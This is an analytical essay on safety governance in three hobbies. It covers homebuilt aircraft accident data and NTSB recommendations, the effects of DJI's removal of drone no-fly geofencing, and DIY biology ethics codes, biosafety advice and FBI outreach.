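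Homebuilt pilots who had accidents in that decade had a median of 1,000 hours of total flying time, against 810 for the comparison pilots, but only 61 hours in the type of aircraft they crashed, against 152. The homebuilts were also more likely to be new. About 9% had flown for less than 10 hours when they crashed, compared with 0.3% of the other aircraft.

### The 224 accidents of 2011

Old accident records don't reliably show who built an aircraft or whether it was on a test flight, so the NTSB investigated every homebuilt accident of 2011 in more detail. The 224 accidents involved 227 aircraft carrying 300 people. Fifty-four of the accidents were fatal, killing 67 people.

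Engine failure was the most common kind of accident, affecting 57 aircraft, though only eight of those accidents were fatal. Many of the faults were mundane, such as an oil line that burst after rubbing against a badly placed hose clamp. Loss of control in flight killed more people than engine failure. One 64-year-old student pilot stalled on the first flight of an aircraft he had built. He had never flown an aircraft with a tailwheel, which makes take-off and landing harder.

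Structural failure was rare, so amateurs can evidently build sound airframes. Their problems mostly involve fuel and oil systems and unfamiliar handling, and a single inspection on the ground can do little about the handling.

First flights were especially risky. Of the 224 accidents, 24 (11%) happened on first flights: 10 in newly built aircraft and 14 in used aircraft flown for the first time after being sold. The number of first flights is unknown, but the active fleet was growing by about 500 aircraft a year, so there may have been 500 to 1,000 newly built aircraft. Ten accidents would then mean a 1% to 2% risk on the first flight, roughly 50 to 100 times the risk of an ordinary hour in a homebuilt.

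Used aircraft were involved in 125 of the 227 cases, although only 24% of the owners in EAA's survey had bought theirs used. On those figures, buyers were about three times as likely as builders to have an accident. But the NTSB said it couldn't tell whether buyers ran a higher risk, since the federal register doesn't distinguish them from builders. Still, a buyer lacks the builder's knowledge of the aircraft and may not get a proper manual. In August 2011 a pilot died in Ohio on what was apparently his first flight in a Lancair he had bought 11 months earlier. The aircraft had flown 1,131 hours. Someone who downloads another hobbyist's fine-tuned model is in a similar position if its maker has written nothing about its faults.

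Experienced pilots also have fatal accidents, sometimes with passengers aboard. Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety* describes an Army pilot who took his sister for a ride in another Lancair that April. He had more than 4,500 flight hours and had graduated from the Navy's test pilot school, but he probably took off with the wrong fuel tank selected. The engine stopped and both died.

### Sixteen recommendations

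The NTSB addressed 12 recommendations to the FAA and four to EAA.

| What the NTSB wanted | To the FAA | To EAA |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory test of the fuel system, with a written report | 1 | – |
| FAA acceptance of the test plan, then of the results and flight manual | 2 | – |
| Clear rules on when a second pilot may join a test flight | 1 | – |
| Incentives for training in test flying | 1 | 1 |
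| Use of electronic flight data in testing and maintenance | 2 | 1 |
| Easier access to instructors who own homebuilts | 1 | 1 |
| A coalition to develop and promote training in unfamiliar aircraft | 1 | 1 |
| Checks on documents when an aircraft changes hands, and power to send it back to testing | 2 | – |
| A register that identifies the kit or design | 1 | – |

The request about instructors concerned the rule that an instructor who owned a homebuilt couldn't charge for its use in lessons without a special letter from the FAA. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2012) to the agency, the guidance on getting this letter was deficient and varied between regions. The NTSB had already asked for better training in unfamiliar aircraft in 1999, after the singer John Denver died in a Rutan-designed Long-EZ that somebody else had built.

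The voluntary measures seem to have moved fastest. EAA's slides from soon after the study already offer a list of instructors with the special letter and describe a coalition of owners' clubs. In them, EAA also promises to improve safety "without new regulation", which suggests it didn't favor the compulsory measures. The FAA now allows a second pilot on some test flights. It's less clear how far the FAA went with the fuel test and the review of test plans, which would have applied to every builder, including those who never ask for advice.

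Builders didn't welcome all of it. Kitplanes called the idea of a second pilot surprising and pointed out that the more successful kit makers already supplied handbooks.

### The fatal-accident counts since then

In *Experimental Aircraft Show Improved Safety Stats*, Phelps reports 37 fatal accidents across the whole experimental category in fiscal 2024, which ended that September, against an FAA ceiling of 46. The 37 were 29 homebuilts, five light-sport aircraft, two exhibition aircraft and one research aircraft. The NTSB's count of 54 for 2011 covers only homebuilts, so the comparable figure for fiscal 2024 is 29.

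The later totals below come from EAA statements, including *Accident Numbers Round-Off Fiscal Year Well Under FAA Limit* (2017) and its 2026 update, and from news reports such as AVweb's *Experimental Aircraft Accident Rate Falls*, AOPA's *EAA* and Mammoth Times' *Experimental Category Aircraft Safety Record at All-Time Best* (2024).

| Period | All experimental aircraft | FAA ceiling | Homebuilts only |
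|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2011 | – | – | 54 |
| About fiscal 2014 | 61 | – | 40 |
| Fiscal 2017 | 45 | – | about 30 |
| Fiscal 2018 | 44 | 51 | – |
| Fiscal 2020 | 44 | 48 | 32 |
| Fiscal 2022 | about 56 | – | 39 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 37 | 46 | 29 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 42 | 43 | 29 |

The table leaves out 2012 because the sources conflict. EAA's slides give 44 fatal accidents for the fiscal year, 25 of them in homebuilts, while the AVweb news item *EAA* gives 73 for 2012. A drop from 54 homebuilt accidents to 25 within a year or so seems unlikely, so the slides may show a partial count.

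Staying under the ceiling is a modest achievement. In 2017 the FAA set it 1% below the average of the previous three years, so even without any improvement the count would stay under it nearly half the time by chance. With about 30 fatal accidents a year, chance moves the total by five or six in either direction, so the rise from 37 to 42 in 2025 means little, especially as the homebuilt figure didn't change. But the fall from 54 to below 30 for three years in a row is too large to be chance.

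Fewer flying hours could also produce fewer accidents, as AVweb warned during an earlier drop. EAA says hours have risen, but it gives no figure for homebuilts, and its 2024 statement seems to be about general aviation as a whole (roughly, all civil flying except airlines and charters). At the 2010 rate, 29 fatal accidents would correspond to about 550,000 hours, so homebuilt flying would need to have fallen by almost 40% to explain the whole drop. That seems unlikely, though a published rate would settle it.

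### Did the advisers do it?

EAA credits its advisers and other programmes for the improvement, and Phelps quotes its safety chief, Sean Elliott, who says FAA officials have told the association the same. But fatal accidents in other aircraft also fell, by about a third. Homebuilts had 54 fatal accidents in 2011, which was 21% of the general aviation total and implies about 203 in other aircraft. According to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026), the total for 2024 was 164, which leaves about 135 for other aircraft. The two totals may not cover exactly the same aircraft, but if homebuilt accidents had fallen at the same rate, there would have been 36 instead of the actual 29. Most of the improvement could therefore come from whatever made general aviation safer as a whole, and the remaining difference of seven accidents is only slightly larger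 than the normal random variation from year to year.

The trend has continued. General aviation had 0.61 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2025, its lowest rate ever, according to GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Winter 2026* (2026), the newsletter of a joint government and industry safety committee. By late August the rate for fiscal 2026 was 0.52, according to the summer issue.

The NTSB's data give little sign that kits prevented accidents, although better kits are a natural explanation for any extra gain and the NTSB thought kits had probably improved design and construction. Kits made up 80% of the owner-built aircraft in the 2011 accidents and 79% of the finished aircraft in the survey. Among used aircraft, the shares were 67% and 66%. Kit aircraft may fly more hours, which would make them safer per hour, but nobody has shown that here.

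Allowing a second pilot can't explain much of the decline either. Only eight of the 54 fatal accidents in 2011 happened during the test period, so the rule could have prevented at most eight that year, and the total has fallen by 25.

Training before the first flight has more support. The NTSB pointed out that 58% of surveyed builders had trained for their new aircraft, while investigators found evidence of a training requirement for only 8% of the pilots in the 2011 accidents. But pilots can train without being required to, so it is fairer to compare requirements in both groups. In the survey, insurers had required training of 37% of kit builders, 15% of those who worked from plans and 3% of those with their own designs, or about 32% overall. The figure for builders in the accidents was 9 out of 102. The gap is still large, though investigators can't interview pilots who died, and some requirements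 will have gone unrecorded.

Training required by insurers is in some ways better evidence that training helps than voluntary training is. Insurers presumably require it of pilots they consider inexperienced, who should crash more than average, yet these pilots seem to have crashed less. But insurers cannot influence people who go without cover, and 15% of kit builders and 37% of original designers in the survey said they were self-insured.

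The evidence on Technical Counselors is similar. They had helped about 14% of the builders in the 2011 accidents, compared with 43% of the builders in the survey (roughly 1,600 of 3,766). At face value, builders who used a counselor had less than a quarter of the accident risk of those who didn't.

Builders who invite a stranger to criticise two years of their work are probably careful already, a problem statisticians call self-selection. Suppose that counselors have no effect, and that 4,000 of 10,000 builders are careful people who ask for one. If 0.5% of them crash and 2% of the other 6,000 do, there will be 20 crashes in the first group and 120 in the second. Builders who had a counselor would then account for 14% of the crashes, the same share as in 2011.

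Temperament alone seems unlikely to produce a fourfold difference, which is some reason to think that the counselors help. However, EAA promoted the survey to its own members, the people most likely to know a counselor, and investigators often had little information about how an aircraft was built. Both problems would exaggerate the gap. The timing also gives EAA's case little support, because EAA was already calling both adviser programmes longstanding in its slides in the years when homebuilts had their worst recorded rates. The programmes could explain the later fall in those rates only if they reached more people or gave better advice.

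EAA could find out more by matching counselors' visits to accident records and comparing builders of the same kit with similar flying experience. A better test would use something that changes access to advice without changing who wants it, such as a counselor moving away from a town. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study.

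## Consumer drones: a no-fly limit built in by the maker and then removed

Model aircraft hobbyists had clubs for decades before anyone sold a ready-to-fly drone. The main body in the United States is the Academy of Model Aeronautics, founded in 1936. It writes safety guidelines, insures its members and works with local clubs that run flying fields. Building a model could take weeks and flying it without crashing took practice, so beginners had good reason to seek out experienced hobbyists.

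In 2012 Congress gave the hobby's own rules legal standing. It barred the FAA from making new rules for recreational model aircraft flown under the safety guidelines of a nationwide community-based organisation, which in practice meant the Academy of Model Aeronautics.

The arrangement suited club members, but soon most people flying small aircraft didn't belong to a club. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a four-rotor drone that used GPS to hold its position, so a beginner could fly it on the day it arrived. Hobbyists had done some of the groundwork through DIY Drones, an online community started in 2007 that helped develop a free autopilot called ArduPilot. Phantom buyers didn't need to know any of them. By 2025 Americans owned about 1.87 million recreational drones, according to an FAA forecast in *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors,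 the GAO. The academy has had roughly 200,000 members at most. In Britain, the UK Airprox Board's *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace* dates a surge in reported near misses involving drones to 2014.

In 2018 Congress replaced the 2012 arrangement with one that no longer relied on the hobby's rules alone. Recreational flyers must still follow the guidelines of a recognised hobby organisation, whether or not they belong to it, but the organisation must now develop them with the FAA. Flyers must also register, pass a knowledge test, generally stay below 400 feet and get approval to fly near most large airports.

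### A drone that refused to take off

In addition to the hobby's guidelines and the new law, DJI had built a third restraint into its drones. This was geofencing, which means drawing virtual boundaries on a map and making a device respond to them. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, explains that a DJI drone used GPS to check its position against a map of no-fly zones, then warned the pilot and would not enter them. The zones dated from 2013 and covered places such as airports, prisons and power plants.

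Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes how the built-in limit worked in the most restricted zones. A drone inside a zone could not start its motors, and one that reached the edge from outside slowed down and hovered. If a drone got in anyway, it landed itself, and the pilot could steer it sideways but couldn't stop the descent.

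In late 2015, DJI added temporary restrictions, such as those over wildfires and sports events. It also let users unlock some zones themselves if they had verified their accounts by registering a phone number and credit card. To unlock other zones, users had to apply to DJI and wait for a review.

A determined person could still have got around the limit. Besides the official unlocking, there were software and hardware hacks, and a hobbyist who built a drone around ArduPilot could leave the limit out. A drone with the limit also needed an internet connection before the flight to learn about a new temporary restriction. Most rival makers had no comparable limit, although the American company 3D Robotics introduced a version in 2015.

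The safeguard was meant for people who didn't know they were doing anything wrong. Tom Adams, who used to protect restricted sites from drones and now works for the detection company DroneShield, describes such cases in Commercial UAV News. Dozens of times, his team detected a DJI drone or its controller being switched off and on inside restricted airspace, evidently because the owner couldn't work out why the motors wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to find the owner and explain before the drone took off.

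Very few buyers seem to have chosen other brands to avoid the limit, since DJI continued to dominate the market even though competitors sold drones without one.

### January 2025

On 9 January 2025 a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire near Los Angeles, leaving a hole of about three by six inches in its left wing. The aircraft landed safely but was taken out of service for repairs. The drone's pilot later pleaded guilty to a federal charge.

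Four days after the collision, DJI turned its American no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app now shows an alert, and the pilot can dismiss it and keep flying. DJI had made the same change in Britain, Germany, France, Belgium and some other European countries in January 2024, and began extending it to all remaining markets in November 2025 (DJI, 2025).

The collision is a poor argument for or against geofencing, despite how bad the timing looked. Moore points out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the firefighting aircraft seems to have stayed outside the temporary restrictions in force that day. If so, a working geofence might not have stopped the drone. The hard limits were also still in place when the collision happened.

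DJI gave several reasons for the change. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade none had made geofencing compulsory. (The FAA confirmed that it doesn't require geofencing, and a 2015 Senate bill to require it had stalled.) DJI's maps followed an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's airspace, which confused people. A pilot with instant FAA approval still had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone, a serious problem for rescue services. DJI also said the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", and denied that the change was related to American moves to ban its products.

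Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the change. In Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, he refers to "substantial evidence over the years" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, but he doesn't cite particular studies there. He expected the change to matter most among pilots who know little about airspace. Adams was sure that incidents would rise. The marketing chief of Dedrone, another detection company, was more cautious in a later interview with Commercial UAV News, saying that accidents like the Los Angeles collision could become more common. Both companies sell protection against drones, so they benefit from worry about drone accidents.

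DJI also argued that geofencing had always been educational and never a means of enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with geofencing that kept a drone from starting its motors. DJI's point about delays is strong, but the company could have addressed it by accepting the FAA's approvals automatically instead of removing the limit for everybody.

The change is an unusually clean test of a default safeguard, which stays on unless the user turns it off, like a language model's trained refusals. The same company made the same product before and after, and a software update removed the limit from drones that people already owned.

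### American sightings

The FAA publishes reports from pilots, police and the public of drones seen near airports. Most of the figures below come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*. The count for early 2024 is calculated from Airspace Watch (2025), which reports that the count for the first quarter of 2025 was about 25.6% higher.

| Quarter | Sightings near airports | DJI's hard limits |
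|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | about 327 | In force |
| January–March 2025 | 411 | Removed from 13 January |
| April–June 2025 | 617 | Gone |
| July–September 2025 | 532 | Gone |
| October–December 2025 | 304 | Gone |
| January–March 2026 | 320 | Gone |
| April–June 2026 | 601 | Gone |

The near-doubling in Magill's headline is mostly seasonal, since people fly more in spring and summer. Compared with the same months of 2024, sightings rose by a quarter in the first months of 2025, as the critics predicted. But a year later, with the limits still gone, the count was back to roughly its 2024 level.

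Another plausible explanation for the early jump is that people were looking for drones and so reported more of them. In December 2024, Americans were so worried about mysterious drones over New Jersey that they sent federal agencies more than 5,000 reports in a few weeks, many probably of ordinary planes, satellites and planets.

Longer comparisons also offer little support for the critics' case. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 147 sightings a month in 2016 and 188 a month in the first nine months of 2017, when geofencing was in force. The 2025 average was about 155. The older counts may include sightings away from airports, so the comparison isn't exact, but a large and lasting rise would probably still have been visible.

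However, sightings are a bad measure of what hobbyists do. In June 2026 the crew of a JetBlue flight reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage. Drones are often reported at such heights but rarely fly there. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded university study, tracked 6,037 drone flights and found that only 138 (2.3%) went above 1,200 feet.

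Most real violations go unreported. Around Daytona Beach airport in Florida, ASSURE's sensors recorded 161 flights above the FAA's mapped height limits between February and August 2024. People reported five sightings there in the first nine months of that year. Some of the 161 flights may have had special permission, but even if half did, people would have reported only about one violation in 16. Violations could therefore have risen a good deal without showing up in the FAA's count.

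### Data from sensors

It would be better to compare sensor records from before and after the limits were removed. In ASSURE's data for 2024, when the limits were in force, 48% of flights in the mapped area around Daytona Beach went above the permitted height, as did 26% around Terre Haute, Indiana. A follow-up study with records up to November 2025 found 58%, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site whose editor links the figure to the loss of geofencing.

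The evidence doesn't support that link, because the later figure comes from many more places and nobody has published it for the same airports in both years. Geofencing also never enforced the FAA's height map, since DJI used different boundaries. ASSURE predicted that removing the limits would increase incursions, but its data collection ended before the change, and it says the actual effect is unknown.

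The closest thing to direct evidence is a 2019 study by Wallace and colleagues, who placed an AeroScope, DJI's own drone detector, near Daytona Beach airport and compared the flights it picked up with DJI's zones. They found the zones "relatively ineffective" (quoted in AVweb) at deterring pilots unless they restricted the drone. Warnings alone, or limits that a pilot could easily override, made little difference.

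This finding matters because DJI later replaced hard limits, which seemed to work, with warnings, which didn't. But the finding comes from one town, where a racetrack and waterways attract drone pilots, and Flight Safety Foundation notes that the researchers thought many of their findings wouldn't apply elsewhere. The strictest zones were also probably in places such as runways, where fewer people want to fly, so some of the difference between hard limits and warnings may come from the locations.

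The US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, against 125 in the previous seven years combined, according to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year*. Of the 218, 184 were at the two big Los Angeles fires, which started before DJI's change and kept burning after it. Without their dates, those sightings aren't evidence for or against an effect of the change. The other 34 are nearly double the earlier average of 18 a year, which suggests the change may have led to more flights over fires, but the Los Angeles collision had also made fire crews more alert to drones.

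### DJI's claim about Europe

Finding no evidence of increased risk does not establish that risk stayed level or fell, and the European figures show why. The British near-miss and airport figures come from the UK Airprox Board and PoliticsHome, and the air ambulance figures come from a separate DroneXL article (2026). The German count is from *Air traffic in Germany 2025* (2026), published by DFS, the country's air traffic control company. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA* and its report on the previous year, *EASA publishes new data on serious drone accidents and incidents*, cover the European Union's aviation safety agency.

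| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: near misses with drones or unidentified objects | about 84 | 90 | – |
| UK: unidentified drones at airports | 43 | 70 | 83 by 9 October |
| UK: air ambulance flights disrupted | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Germany: air traffic disruptions | – | 161 | 225 |
| EU agency: accidents and serious incidents with crewed aircraft | 2 | 7 | – |

British near misses involving drones rose by about 7% in the first year without the limits, while near misses between ordinary aircraft rose by 12%. That comparison shows no noticeable effect from the change. The rise at British airports looks far more alarming and is too large to be due to chance, but the removal can't have caused it if DJI kept its mandatory zones around those airports in 2024, as The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing* indicates.

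The European agency's increase from two incidents to seven could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, a split at least that uneven would still occur nearly one time in five. In Germany, DFS says new police detection equipment could explain the increase in 2025. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz suspected Russia of being behind most of that autumn's incidents. If he was right, hobbyists were not responsible for most of them.

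Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, has used antennas in several cities to record drones that come within one nautical mile of a crewed aircraft. It recorded 1,743 such encounters in 2023 and 3,833 in 2024. But Eurocontrol had installed more antennas, and the share of drone flights with an encounter stayed roughly stable, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Recorded encounters between drones, piloted aircraft in European cities "doubled in 2024"*. The stable share mildly supports DJI's position.

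DJI removed the limits in Germany, France and Belgium in January 2024, in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and in the rest of the EU in January 2025. If the same type of sensor had been running in all three groups, researchers could have used these staggered dates to settle whether incursions rose in each country after DJI removed the limits there. DJI could also publish how many take-offs its drones blocked each month, and how many pilots now dismiss the warnings in the same places. Nobody seems to have published the comparison or DJI's figures.

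On present evidence, removing the no-fly limit didn't cause a lasting surge in reported sightings, but a moderate rise in real incursions remains quite possible. The change probably made some difference to the owners Adams saw switching their drones off and on.

### What replaced the limit

DJI cited Remote ID, which the FAA began enforcing in early 2024, as one reason drones no longer needed geofencing. A drone with Remote ID broadcasts its serial number, its position and the position of the pilot's controls. Owners of older drones can add Remote ID with a separate module. Clubs and other recognised organisations can apply for designated fields where members can fly without it, another way American law treats organised hobbyists differently.

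Geofencing stopped a careless pilot before take-off, whereas Remote ID helps police find the pilot afterwards, if someone nearby has a receiver and knows how to use it. Receivers can't pick up the signal much beyond ten miles, and often not that far. GAO's *Drones* (2024) reports that groups representing police forces said the FAA hadn't explained how they could use the system.

Many drones don't broadcast Remote ID. In April 2025 ASSURE found Remote ID equipment listed on 50% of commercial registrations and only 30.5% of recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169). Recreational drones under 250 grams don't need to be registered or to carry Remote ID, and they are popular. DJI's Mini 4 Pro, which weighs just under the threshold, was the most common model in the follow-up study, at 19% of the drones detected. Most of Eurocontrol's encounters also involved drones under 250 grams. DJI used to geofence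 these models too, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* notes, so when it stopped, it removed the main technical restraint on drones that Remote ID doesn't cover.

Americans who fly for fun must also take the Recreational UAS Safety Test, known as TRUST. It is free and online, and people can correct wrong answers, so nobody really fails. By November 2025 people had obtained 1,226,168 certificates, according to DroneXL, compared with 371,334 recreational registrations. The certificate count includes people who have since given up flying and people who retook the test after losing their certificate, so comparing it with the 1.87 million drones overstates how many current flyers have taken the test. ASSURE's researchers still expect recreational flyers to know less about the rules than commercial pilots, who take a proper exam. There doesn't seem to be a study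 of whether people fly more safely after taking TRUST.

Most drone flyers will never meet an inspector. FAA (2026) lists 18 fines, from $1,771 to $36,770, for violations between 2023 and 2025, plus action against the licences of eight pilots in 2025. The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. Another, for $20,371, was for flying in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home, on 13 January 2025, the day DJI began removing its no-fly limits.

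Even if only one in ten of the 1,864 sightings near airports in 2025 was a real violation, there would be about ten violations that year for every fine on the list, which covers three years. Fines that rare can deter people who have heard about them, but people who don't know the rule exists can hardly learn it that way. In 2026 the FAA changed its policy to require legal action when a drone endangers the public or enters restricted airspace, with fines of up to $75,000 per violation.

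## Do-it-yourself biology: codes of ethics and contact with the FBI

Do-it-yourself biology means doing biology experiments outside universities, companies and government laboratories. Unlike most drone buyers, amateur biologists usually need to meet other hobbyists, because a laboratory is expensive and the skills are hard to learn alone. In 2008 Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started DIYbio.org, a website and message board, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Through it they organised evenings in bars where people did simple experiments, such as extracting DNA from strawberries.

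Within about two years, some groups had moved from kitchens and garages into community laboratories, which are funded by membership fees, classes and donations. Genspace opened in Brooklyn in December 2010, and BioCurious in Sunnyvale, California, in 2011. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reported that membership cost roughly $85 to $100 a month and that Europe and North America had at least 14 such laboratories by late 2013.

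### Who came and what they made

Grushkin and colleagues surveyed 359 people online in early 2013. More than four in five had a degree, and 19% had a doctorate. Their experiments were mostly basic. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. Nearly all worked at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels, which covers organisms that don't normally cause disease and allows work on an open bench. Only 12 of 210 people had worked at Level 2, mostly with human cells.

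These hobbyists mainly made existing equipment cheaper, whereas von Hippel would expect hobbyists to invent things with new functions. Their best-known product is OpenPCR, a kit for a machine that copies DNA. It cost $600, when professional machines cost more than $2,000. Three Dutch hobbyists won $52,000 for a handheld malaria test and started a company. A community laboratory in Vancouver developed a shared method for engineering yeast. But *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) quotes one Canadian member as saying "there's not too much to show for it".

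The most famous project raised almost $500,000 in 30 days on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in 2013. The team, which had started at BioCurious, promised more than 6,000 backers seeds for a plant that would glow in the dark. The seeds fell outside US rules because the team planned to insert the genes with a "gene gun". The team also offered home kits, but these used a regulated bacterium, so Grushkin and colleagues warned that recipients might need a federal permit. Kickstarter then barred projects from offering genetically modified organisms as rewards, and the team never delivered the seeds.

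### Two codes of ethics

DIYbio.org wanted rules before the hobby grew. Its *Safety* page lists amateur rocketry among the hobbies whose norms it hoped to match. In 2011 Bobe and Todd Kuiken of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, organised two congresses. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and six American groups met in San Francisco in July. Kuiken explains in Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* that the organisers thought rules would work only if the groups agreed on them together.

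They wanted a single global code, as *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* recounts, but ended up with two. DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* reproduces both.

| Where the principle appears | Principles |
|---|---|
| Both codes | Transparency, safety, open access, education, peaceful purposes |
| European code only | Modesty, community (listening to concerns and answering honestly), respect for living things, responsibility, accountability |
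| North American code only | Respect for the environment, tinkering |

The only text on safety in both codes is "Adopt safe practices." By contrast, Stine's first rocket code had 15 rules and a reason for each. The biology codes don't mention which organisms are suitable, how to contain them or dispose of waste, or whether people may experiment on themselves. They set no penalties and don't require anyone to report an accident. Under the European code, people should remain accountable, but it doesn't name anyone they are accountable to.

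*DIY-Bio* links the differences between the American and European codes to American entrepreneurship and European community building. The European code does focus more on duties to other people, but neither code mentions business, and the differences might only reflect who helped draft each one. Many groups link to the codes on their websites, which is weak evidence that the codes change anyone's behavior. Nobody has formally revised either one since 2011.

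The codes were probably not meant as technical manuals. In January 2013 DIYbio.org added a free advice service, Ask a Biosafety Expert, with money from the Wilson Center and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Anyone could submit a question online, and professional biosafety officers would discuss it and publish an answer. They were volunteers, like the advisers in homebuilt aviation.

Figures on use of the service are patchy. Bobe (2013), in *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, announced it with three experts and did not know how many questions to expect. An early copy of the archive, *Ask a biosafety professional your question*, lists three answers from the first two months, including one about using nitrogen gas in a small laboratory. After a gap of a couple of months, Bobe (2014), in *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, reported 14 volunteers and six answers in recent weeks. The message board had 3,300 members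 by then, so very few members can have used the service. Google Groups shows 2,073 views for the launch announcement and eight for one of the first answers, although these counts probably exclude people who read by email.

The service closed after several years. In the closure notice, also titled *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, Bobe admits that the experts often knew little about the asker's workspace, which matters a lot for safety, and invites foundations to fund a successor.

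### Contact with the FBI

The FBI had already had one embarrassing encounter with amateur biology. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist who used harmless bacteria in his work, called for help when his wife died at home in Buffalo, New York. The police noticed his laboratory equipment, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors charged him instead with mail and wire fraud, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

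By the time community laboratories opened, the FBI wanted to get to know the hobbyists before any trouble arose. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate ran conferences and paid for people to fly in. BioCurious hosted the 2012 meeting, which included hobbyists from abroad. Members of American laboratories got to know particular agents, whom they could call about anything suspicious. The FBI also introduced some members to their local police and fire departments.

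The FBI hoped that members would report their concerns. At the 2012 meeting, agents brought up the flying lessons that the September 11 hijackers had taken, something they would now expect instructors to report. The implied comparison was with a laboratory that teaches genetic engineering to strangers.

Grushkin and colleagues thought the meetings built trust. Hobbyists learned what worried the FBI, and agents who understood the hobby could respond sensibly to a false alarm, which might have spared Kurtz four years of trouble. Grushkin and colleagues were well informed but not neutral, since Grushkin co-founded Genspace and Kuiken had helped to organise the codes. *This Is a New Thing in the World* (Scroggins, 2017), an ethnography of BioCurious, argues that the FBI helped the hobby to spread, as a side effect of the conferences. Few other organisations would have paid for so many scattered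 hobbyists to meet.

Critics, particularly in Europe, saw the FBI's outreach as surveillance, because an agency with the power to arrest people was encouraging members of an open community to watch one another. They also thought the FBI was focused on the wrong risk. A laboratory full of harmless bacteria is a poor place to make a weapon, and, as Grushkin and colleagues point out, someone who smuggled in a dangerous pathogen would mostly endanger themselves. Spills, badly handled waste and reckless self-experiments are much more likely, and a biosafety officer is more useful than a counterterrorism agent for dealing with them.

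Distrust affected the advice service too. *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs* (Juul, 2014), written from the address of a Danish hackerspace (a shared workshop), raised the worry that people who asked a question could be setting themselves up for "a visit from the authorities". Leaving contact details was optional, but Juul didn't think that made the service anonymous. Someone who fears being reported may not ask for advice, so the FBI's outreach could have made hobbyists less safe in this respect.

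European authorities were watching as well. *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) cites a British regulator who said that the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety, gathers covert "intelligence" on the hobby. Its open contact with laboratories was sporadic, so British hobbyists may have been monitored without getting the relationships with the authorities that Americans got in return.

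It's hard to tell whether the FBI's outreach prevented anything. Nobody seems to have published how many concerns members reported or whether any of those concerns mattered. There is no known plot in a community laboratory, but we'd expect that if the outreach worked and also if no terrorist ever wanted to join.

### The laboratory that can refuse, and the person at home

Unlike the codes of ethics, a community laboratory can turn people away. At Genspace, the directors assess each new member and project, and *The Scientist* reports that an outside board has advised them since December 2011. At BioCurious, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, everyone who wants to work at the bench must take a safety orientation, whatever their qualifications. A committee can approve, change or reject experiments with organisms that aren't on an approved list.

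Some BioCurious members had built a machine that printed living cells like an inkjet printer, and they wanted to print mammalian tissue. The laboratory refused. Its explanation, reproduced in Bobe (2013), *Special safety issues when planning to work with amphibian cells?*, was that this would need Level 2 facilities, which it didn't have. BioCurious then asked the biosafety experts about using amphibian or reptile cells instead, so the refusal moved the group towards a safer version of the same project.

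Members put up with this because the laboratory has things they want. British members told Eireiner they could get materials there that they couldn't order to a home address. Many DNA suppliers have agreed to ship only to businesses, although home experimenters quoted in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* say the suppliers don't check.

Hobbyists who work alone at home have no safety committee or colleagues nearby. Grushkin and colleagues found that only 8% of respondents, 23 people, worked exclusively at home, and concluded that most hobbyists were easy to reach through groups. But people who work alone are the least likely to hear about a community survey, so the real share is probably higher. One such hobbyist wrote to the biosafety service to ask whether it was safe to work alone. The answer, in *What requirements should I have to conduct safe and harmless experiments?*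 (2014), was to stick to the lowest-risk organisms, but a beginner who didn't think to ask would not have seen it.

Home kits made it easier to do biology outside a laboratory. In late 2015 Josiah Zayner, a biophysicist who had worked at NASA, began raising money to sell kits for editing the genes of bacteria and yeast with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise gene-editing method. He used Kickstarter's rival Indiegogo, perhaps because of Kickstarter's ban, although that isn't clear. He eventually raised more than $62,000, six times his goal. Kuiken thought the campaign broke the code of ethics, because its video showed Petri dishes stored next to food in a fridge, but the code gave nobody the power to act.

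### Injections in public

In October 2017 Zayner injected his own forearm with CRISPR material at a conference in San Francisco, in front of an online audience. He was trying to disable a gene that limits muscle growth, but the injection had no visible effect. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, who ran a small company called Ascendance Biomedical, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment on stage in Austin, Texas. (Eireiner attributes the Austin injection to Zayner.) Zayner soon said that he regretted his own public injection and feared that somebody would get hurt.

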